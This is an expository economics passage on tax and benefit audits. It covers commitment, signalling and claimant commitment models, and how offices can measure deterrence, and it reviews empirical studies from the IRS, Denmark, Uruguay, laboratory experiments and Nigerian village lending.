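Even a tax office that keeps its promise to audit may be bad at finding hidden income. Kotowski, Weisbach and Zeckhauser (2014), in *Signaling with Audits*, study an office that can commit to its audit rates but is either strong or weak, and only the office knows which. A strong office always discovers the true income, while a weak one discovers nothing. Their example is the IRS, which for many years was relatively weak at finding Americans' income abroad.

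A weak office can sometimes pass for a strong one. Suppose half of the taxpayers are rich and owe 10, the others owe nothing, an audit costs 4, and taxpayers think there is an 80% chance that the office is strong. A strong office can collect at most 16, including the tax, from a liar it catches. If both kinds of office audit about 78% of low reports, a rich taxpayer expects to pay 10 whether or not they lie, so they may as well be honest. The weak office then collects as much as the strong one, and because no one lies, its audits never reveal how little it can find.

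Larger penalties can destroy this equilibrium. If the maximum penalty is 30, about 42% of low reports would need an audit. A strong office that audited slightly fewer would tempt every rich taxpayer to lie. It would then earn about 4.6 per taxpayer from catching them, compared with 4.2 if they were honest. In this example, honest reporting requires a maximum between 12.5 and 20. Kotowski and colleagues prove that when the maximum is high enough, some rich taxpayers lie to a strong office in every equilibrium. Lowering the maximum could therefore make people more honest, whereas it makes them less honest when everyone knows that the office is strong.

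Under some conditions a strong office can prove its strength, but only by spending so much on audits that a weak office wouldn't copy it. Suppose an audit costs 6 and the maximum is 11. The strong office collects 5 per taxpayer and has to spend all of it, for example by auditing every low report and two thirds of the high ones. The audits of high reports serve only to prove the office's strength. Kotowski and colleagues suggest that a lavish head office could send the same signal.

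### When the claimants can commit

In their study of transit benefits, *Combatting Misreporting Fraud in Government Benefits Programs*, Jalota, Tsao and Pavone (2024) reverse the order of moves, so that claimants first choose how often to lie. The administrator knows this rate but not which claims are false, and audits only if it expects the repayments and fines to exceed the cost.

Claimants then lie just rarely enough that audits aren't worthwhile. In the equilibrium that is worst for the administrator, it never audits anyone. The inspection game shows how this compares with the other cases:

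| Who can commit | Audit rate | Reports that are lies | Principal's average payoff | Agent's average payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The principal | just over 25% | 0% | −0.25 | 0 |
| No one | 25% | 25% | −0.25 | 0 |
| The agents | 0% | 25% | −0.25 | 0.25 |

The principal loses the same amount each time. When the agents can commit, they keep the money that would otherwise have paid for audits.

The threat of an audit still limits the fraud. If *c* is the cost of an audit, *k* the fine and *d* the difference between the highest and lowest benefit, the average overpayment per claimant is at most

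*c* × *d* / (*k* + *d*).

In the Washington case study, the benefits are $50 and $105 a month and the fine is $300. If an audit cost $50, overpayments would average at most $7.75 a month. The official estimate of potentially fraudulent claims in 2006 works out to about $21 a month for each of the 4,000 employees examined.

If claimants don't collude, the administrator also needs only enough money in reserve for a single audit, however many claimants there are, because it can threaten to audit anyone who starts to lie more often. The 100 claimants who could all lie safely when the office had only 10 audits could not do so here. If groups of claimants can coordinate, the budget must grow with the size of the largest group.

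All this depends on the administrator knowing how often each claimant lies. An administrator is unlikely to know this about someone who files one claim a year and whose lies go undetected. An insurer is more likely to know it about a hospital that bills it thousands of times a year, since it can compare those bills with the bills of similar hospitals. Jalota and colleagues show that their limits on lies and overpayments also hold if claimants instead take the audit rates as given, though the administrator may then have to carry out some audits. Audits can also occur if their cost varies and only the administrator knows the current cost, because claimants then sometimes lie often enough to make auditing worthwhile when it is cheap.

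## Testing whether audits make reports honest

The administrator in Jalota and colleagues' model knows how often each claimant lies, but a real audit office usually knows only how many lies it caught and how much money it recovered. It can't tell from these numbers whether its audits keep people honest. In an earlier example, an office's audits caught no one but saved more than three times their cost by deterring lies. An office whose auditors were too careless to notice a lie would also catch no one and recover nothing.

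### What an audit office should measure

The most basic figure is the share of reports that are false, which an office can estimate by auditing a random sample. If 10% of reports are false, 400 random audits will usually give an estimate between 7% and 13%. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall from 10% to 5%, the office needs about 430 random audits before the change and 430 after. A small office may have to combine several years of audits. Random audits also deter some lies, because even people the office would never have suspected may be audited.

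A low share of false reports may have nothing to do with audits, so the office should also test how people respond to different audit rates. It could divide claimants at random into two groups and announce in advance that it will audit 10% of one and 30% of the other. If the critical rate is 25%, the simple model predicts that everyone who could gain will lie in the first group and no one will in the second. A smaller difference would suggest that some people never lie, or that some didn't notice or believe the announcement. The office should compare the share of audits that expose a lie, not the number of liars caught, because three times as many audits would catch three times as many liars even if both groups behaved alike.

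It is also useful to know how audits affect people's later reports, which requires a comparison with similar people who were not audited. Suppose an office audits people who claimed unusually large deductions, 10,000 on average, and they claim an average of 7,000 the next year. Many of them had unusual expenses that would not have recurred. If similar people who were not audited drop to 8,000, the audits reduced claims by 1,000, not 3,000. Løyland, Raaum and colleagues (2019) dealt with this problem in *Compliance effects of risk-based tax audits* by using an experiment that assigned audits at random. They studied how wage earners' later deductions depended on the risk score that the tax authority had given them.

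Finally, the office needs to know what one more audit is worth. The benefits include the money the audit recovers and any improvement in later reports, and the drawbacks include the time it takes from the people being checked. The average over all audits can overstate the value of another, because an office that starts with the most promising cases will gain less from the next one.

### Why audits of suspects can't measure lying

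Most offices choose whom to audit by looking for signs of a false report. This makes sense for catching liars, but it teaches an office little about the people it doesn't audit. Suppose an office receives 1,000 reports a year and audits every one that its software flags. By the second year, some liars have learned what triggers a flag.

| | First year | Second year |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged reports | 100 | 60 |
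| False reports among them | 50 | 15 |
| Other reports | 900 | 940 |
| False reports among them | 45 | 80 |
| Share of audits that expose a lie | 50% | 25% |
| Share of all reports that are false | 9.5% | 9.5% |

The office sees its success rate halve and may conclude that people have become more honest, although there are as many lies as before. In the first year it might have wrongly thought that half of all claimants were liars.

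The office can avoid these mistakes and still audit suspects more often than others. In the first year, it could audit a random half of the flagged reports and a random ninth of the others. It would expect to find 25 lies in 50 flagged reports and 5 in 100 others. Each flagged report in the sample stands for two reports and each of the others for nine, so the estimate is 25 × 2 + 5 × 9 = 95 false reports out of 1,000, or 9.5%, which is correct. Without these weights, the office would estimate 20%, from 30 lies in 150 audits.

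### Random audits in Denmark

In *Unwilling or Unable to Cheat*, Kleven, Knudsen and colleagues (2011) analysed an experiment on a representative sample of more than 40,000 Danish taxpayers. The tax authority thoroughly audited a random half of them and did not audit the other half. The following year, it sent letters threatening an audit to randomly chosen people in both halves.

The audits uncovered almost no evasion of income that an employer, a bank or another third party had also reported to the tax authority, but substantial evasion of income that only the taxpayer reported. Total evasion was modest because third parties report most Danish income. Both the audits and the letters led people to report more of the income that no third party reported, and neither affected how much they reported of the rest.

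This fits the simplest model's condition for deterrence. If a worker reports a lower wage than the employer does, a computer can spot the difference, so the chance of detection is close to 100% without an auditor. An office may therefore gain more from a second source of information than from extra audits. The Social Security Administration presumably hopes for such a gain from its checks of bank accounts.

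The experiment is a good test of the assumption that people lie where they can get away with it and respond to the threat of an audit, but it doesn't test whether audits catch every lie. Even a thorough auditor might find nothing if a taxpayer was paid in cash and kept no records, so the true share of false reports could be higher than the measured share.

An office can roughly estimate how many false reports its auditors miss by having two teams check the same reports separately. Suppose the first team finds 40 false reports and the second finds 30, including 24 that the first team also found. The first team therefore caught 80% of the false reports that the second team found. If it caught the same share of all false reports, there are about 50 in total, and the two teams together missed four. These estimates are probably too low, since both teams may miss a well-hidden lie.

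### What an American audit brings in

Boning, Hendren and colleagues (2025), in *A Welfare Analysis of Tax Audits Across the Income Distribution*, estimated the costs and benefits of the IRS's in-person audits of tax returns for 2010 to 2014. The average audit brought in $2.17 for every dollar it cost, before counting any effect on later behaviour.

The estimated return on an audit depends heavily on which costs one includes. According to the 2023 draft by Boning and colleagues, auditing someone in the bottom half of the income distribution takes 28 hours, for which the auditor earns about $1,020. The full cost is $5,218, including management, offices, computers and the hours auditors spend on other work. The return is 96 cents per dollar of full cost, but counting only the auditor's wages would make it look like almost five dollars.

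The estimate of the value of additional audits comes from a period of budget cuts, when the audit rate fell by about 40%. If the IRS had dropped its least productive audits first, revenue per hour of auditing would have risen. It stayed about the same, so the lost audits had probably been as productive as the rest. Restoring them would cost less per audit than the current average, because about 27% of audit costs are fixed.

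The data on later behaviour come from a separate programme of random audits. Each audited taxpayer was matched with someone who had a similar income and return but had not been selected, and both were followed for up to 14 years. The average random audit brought in $1,026 at first. After that, audited taxpayers paid about $300 a year more than their matches, with no clear decline over time. Discounted at 3% a year, these extra payments are worth $3,258, or 3.2 times the initial revenue.

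| Income group | Initial revenue from an extra dollar of audits | Revenue including later payments |
|---|---|---|
| Bottom half | $1.31 | just over $5 |
| 90th to 99th percentile | $2.99 | about $12.50 |
| 99th to 99.9th percentile | $4.35 | $18.20, if later payments follow the average pattern |
| Top 0.1% | $8.63 | $36, if later payments follow the average pattern |

The last two figures in the right-hand column are much less certain than the others. Too few very rich people were randomly audited to measure how they behave afterwards, and the data are consistent with a later effect of five times the initial revenue or with a large negative one. An earlier American study found that audits reduced later payments among people in the top fifth of incomes. Boning and colleagues traced this result to a flaw in the comparison. People with an unusually high income in one year tend to earn less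 later, and the study compared audited taxpayers with others whose high incomes came from different years.

These returns don't fit either of the simplest models of a tax office. If the IRS could commit to an audit plan that kept everyone honest, its audits would find nothing. If it couldn't commit and cared only about money, as in the inspection game, it would keep adding audits until the last one barely covered its cost. The initial revenue from audits is not far above their cost for the bottom half, but several times their cost for the top tenth. IRS officials told the researchers that the agency has no mandate to maximise revenue and aims for broad compliance. Its budget also limits how many audits it can do.

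The long-lasting change in behaviour also doesn't fit the assumption that taxpayers know the audit rate, because someone who already knew it would learn nothing about it from one random audit. An audit may make people think that audits are more common than they had believed, or it may teach them which deductions the law doesn't allow. In the second case, some of the false reports were mistakes, and clearer forms might prevent them more cheaply than audits. Laboratory experiments have often found the opposite reaction, with players lying more after an audit because they think another one is unlikely soon.

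Audits also take taxpayers' time and cost them fees. Boning and colleagues estimated that each dollar of net revenue from extra audits costs taxpayers $1.40 if they are in the bottom half of incomes and $1.13 if they are between the 90th and 99th percentiles. Most of that cost is the tax itself, which the government receives.

The study covers only people who had an in-person audit. It doesn't measure how the threat of such an audit affects everyone else, which is the main effect in Townsend's theory and its successors. If that effect is positive, the true returns are higher than those in the table. Measuring it would require audit rates that vary by place, so that people could react to audits of their neighbours or competitors.

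### Letters to firms in Uruguay

An office can also change what people believe about the audit rate without changing the rate itself. Bergolo, Ceni and colleagues (2023), in *Tax Audits as Scarecrows*, did this through letters that Uruguay's tax authority sent to 20,440 small and medium-sized firms. The main outcome was how much value added tax (VAT) the firms paid over the next year. At the time, the authority had no automatic way to check VAT returns, so it depended heavily on audits.

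Some firms got a standard letter with general information. Others got the same letter with an added paragraph giving the probability of an audit within three years and the size of the penalty. To vary these numbers without deceiving anyone, the researchers calculated them for each letter from a random sample of only 50 similar firms. The samples differed by chance, so some firms read that the probability was 2% and others that it was 25%.

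In the 2021 draft, Bergolo and colleagues report that the added paragraph raised tax payments by about 7.0% in the first year. The effect was half as large in the second year and no longer statistically significant. A different paragraph, saying that evasion doubles the chance of an audit, raised payments by 7.1%. A third, describing the schools and police cars that less evasion could pay for, raised payments by 5.1%, but that effect had almost vanished by the second year.

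They equate the 7.0% rise with a 27% fall in evasion, since Uruguayan firms evade an estimated 26% of VAT. The 27% figure is probably too high, even if the estimate applies to these firms. A firm that evades 26% pays 74 out of every 100 it owes. If it pays 7% more, it pays about 79, so its evasion falls by only about a fifth.

The size of the stated audit probability made little difference. In the 2019 draft, Bergolo and colleagues found that payments rose by 8.8% among firms that had read a probability of 2% to 5%, and by 5.6% among firms that had read 19% to 25%. On average, each extra percentage point in the stated probability raised payments by 0.03%. A standard model of tax evasion, fitted to Uruguay's evasion rate, predicted a rise of 4.55% per point. Larger stated penalties didn't raise payments either.

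Firms had also greatly overestimated the risk of an audit. In a survey about nine months later, owners who had received no information about audits estimated the probability at 41% on average, although the true figure was about 12%. Owners who had received the numbers estimated it at 35% on average. The letters therefore seem to have made firms pay more tax while lowering their estimate of the risk. The survey evidence is weaker than the tax data, because only about 500 firms answered the relevant questions and some may have forgotten the letter by then.

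Bergolo and colleagues think that the letters frightened firms, and that frightened people pay little attention to probabilities. That would explain the main results, but the evidence doesn't rule out a modest response to the stated probabilities. At the upper end of the 90% confidence interval, raising the stated probability from 2% to 25% would increase payments by almost 10%, more than the average effect of the paragraph.

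In a second test, the authority told about 4,000 other firms, which it considered high-risk, that they had either a 25% or a 50% chance of being audited the following year. Bergolo and colleagues describe the estimated difference as small, but the 50% group paid about 9% more. The difference is just short of the usual standard of statistical significance, and before the letters the 50% group had paid less by nearly as much. It is hard to conclude anything except that the response was far weaker than the standard model predicted. In Denmark, Kleven and colleagues' letters stated a chance of either 50% or 100%, and Bergolo and colleagues describe the difference between their effects as negligible.

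The simple condition for deterrence doesn't explain why these firms pay roughly three quarters of their VAT, which is a larger problem than their indifference to the numbers. A firm that evades 100 in tax and gets caught has to pay about 131, so the authority would have to audit 77% of firms to make evasion unprofitable on average. Raising the audit rate from 2% to 25%, or from 25% to 50%, should then change nothing, because evasion is profitable at all of these rates, and also at the 41% that firms believed in. Some firms may be honest on principle, some may dislike risk, and some may have customers who demand a receipt.

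The experiment therefore tests whether agents compare their average gain with their average loss, and most of these firms do not. The authority changed only what firms read, and the effect faded within two years, so the experiment doesn't show that an office could cut its audits and rely on frightening letters. If real audits became very rare, firms would probably notice eventually.

### Audit rules in the laboratory

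Field studies can miss lies that no audit catches. Laboratory experiments avoid this problem because the experimenter assigns everyone's income and so can see every lie. But the stakes are usually small, and the players are often students who have never filed a tax return.

Alm, Cronshaw and McKee (1993) compared purely random audits with rules that base the chance of an audit on what a player reports. The report-based rules led to far more honest reports, even when the random audit rate was 50%. A cutoff rule, which audits reports below a certain income, worked best but required many audits. Rules that let a player's current report trigger audits of past or future reports also worked well.

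This supports one of the theory's main conclusions, that audits should depend on reports. But because the cutoff rule used so many audits, the result doesn't show which rule produces the most honesty for a given budget. A fair comparison would give each rule the same number of audits, or count the audits each rule used against it.

Yim's plan of auditing every low report up to a fixed maximum raises a different concern, that players might settle on lying together. *Deterrence Effects of Auditing Rules* tested the plan in an experiment. Players drew a high or low income and reported it under either a constant audit rate or a maximum number of audits, set so that both should deter lying equally well in theory. The results favoured the maximum as the more cost-effective rule, which is some evidence that the players did not coordinate on lying. Real taxpayers who talk to each other may find it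 easier to coordinate than players in a laboratory.

Offices also have to decide how much to reveal about their audit plans. In *Audit Certainty, Audit Productivity, and Taxpayer Compliance*, Alm and McKee told players before they reported whether they would be audited. Those who expected an audit became more honest, but those who knew they were safe became less honest, and total compliance fell. In the experiment by Chassang and colleagues, by contrast, telling people their place in the queue for enforcement increased payments, probably because each person moved up as others paid, so no one could be sure of being safe. An office that announces its targets should therefore avoid telling anyone that they are not on the list.

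All three tax experiments take the penalties as given and study how people report. None directly tests Townsend's loan contract or the favoured-agent rule. A laboratory test of the favoured-agent rule would be fairly simple. Two players would learn the value of their own projects, and a computer would award a prize under the rule from the earlier example, which ignores any claim by B below 0.4. B has no reason to exaggerate in theory, but might still do so out of hope or confusion, and each exaggeration above 0.4 could lead to an audit. If another player took the funder's role, the experiment could also show whether people are willing to give the prize to A when B claims to have a slightly better project.

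### Loans between neighbours

Townsend explained fixed debt repayments by the cost of checking a borrower's income. If this is right, repayments should vary with income wherever lenders can see it for free, so testing the explanation requires looking at contracts as well as reports.

Four villages in northern Nigeria came close to this case. Udry (1990), in *Credit Markets in Northern Nigeria*, found that information flowed so freely within these villages that borrowers seldom knew anything important that their lenders didn't. As a result, loans lacked the usual protections against hidden information, such as collateral. Udry (1994), in *Risk and Insurance in a Rural Credit Market*, showed that repayments depended on what had happened to both sides since the loan. A borrower whose crop had failed could repay less, and a lender who had suffered a loss could expect more, so the loans also worked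 as insurance.

This is what Townsend's model predicts when audits are free. With hidden incomes and no audits, the repayment would have to be constant. The repayment also depended on the lender's luck, which fits his model of two agents who insure each other, where the ideal transfer depends on both incomes.

This evidence covers only half of the theory, however, because Udry studied villages where people could see one another's incomes and didn't compare them with similar villages where they couldn't. Neighbours might also forgive part of a debt because they are related, or because they expect to need help themselves one day. Udry found that the villagers did not share risk fully efficiently, so even good information left some problems unsolved, such as how to make people pay what they owed.

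A sharper test would compare the same lender's loans to borrowers whose incomes are easy to see and to borrowers whose incomes are hidden. Digital payments may make this possible, because a lender that processes a shop's card sales can see them as they happen. Townsend's explanation would gain support if such lenders let repayments rise and fall with card sales but demanded fixed sums from shops that deal in cash. If they demanded fixed sums from both, the cost of enforcement, which Lacker emphasised, might explain debt better than the cost of audits.
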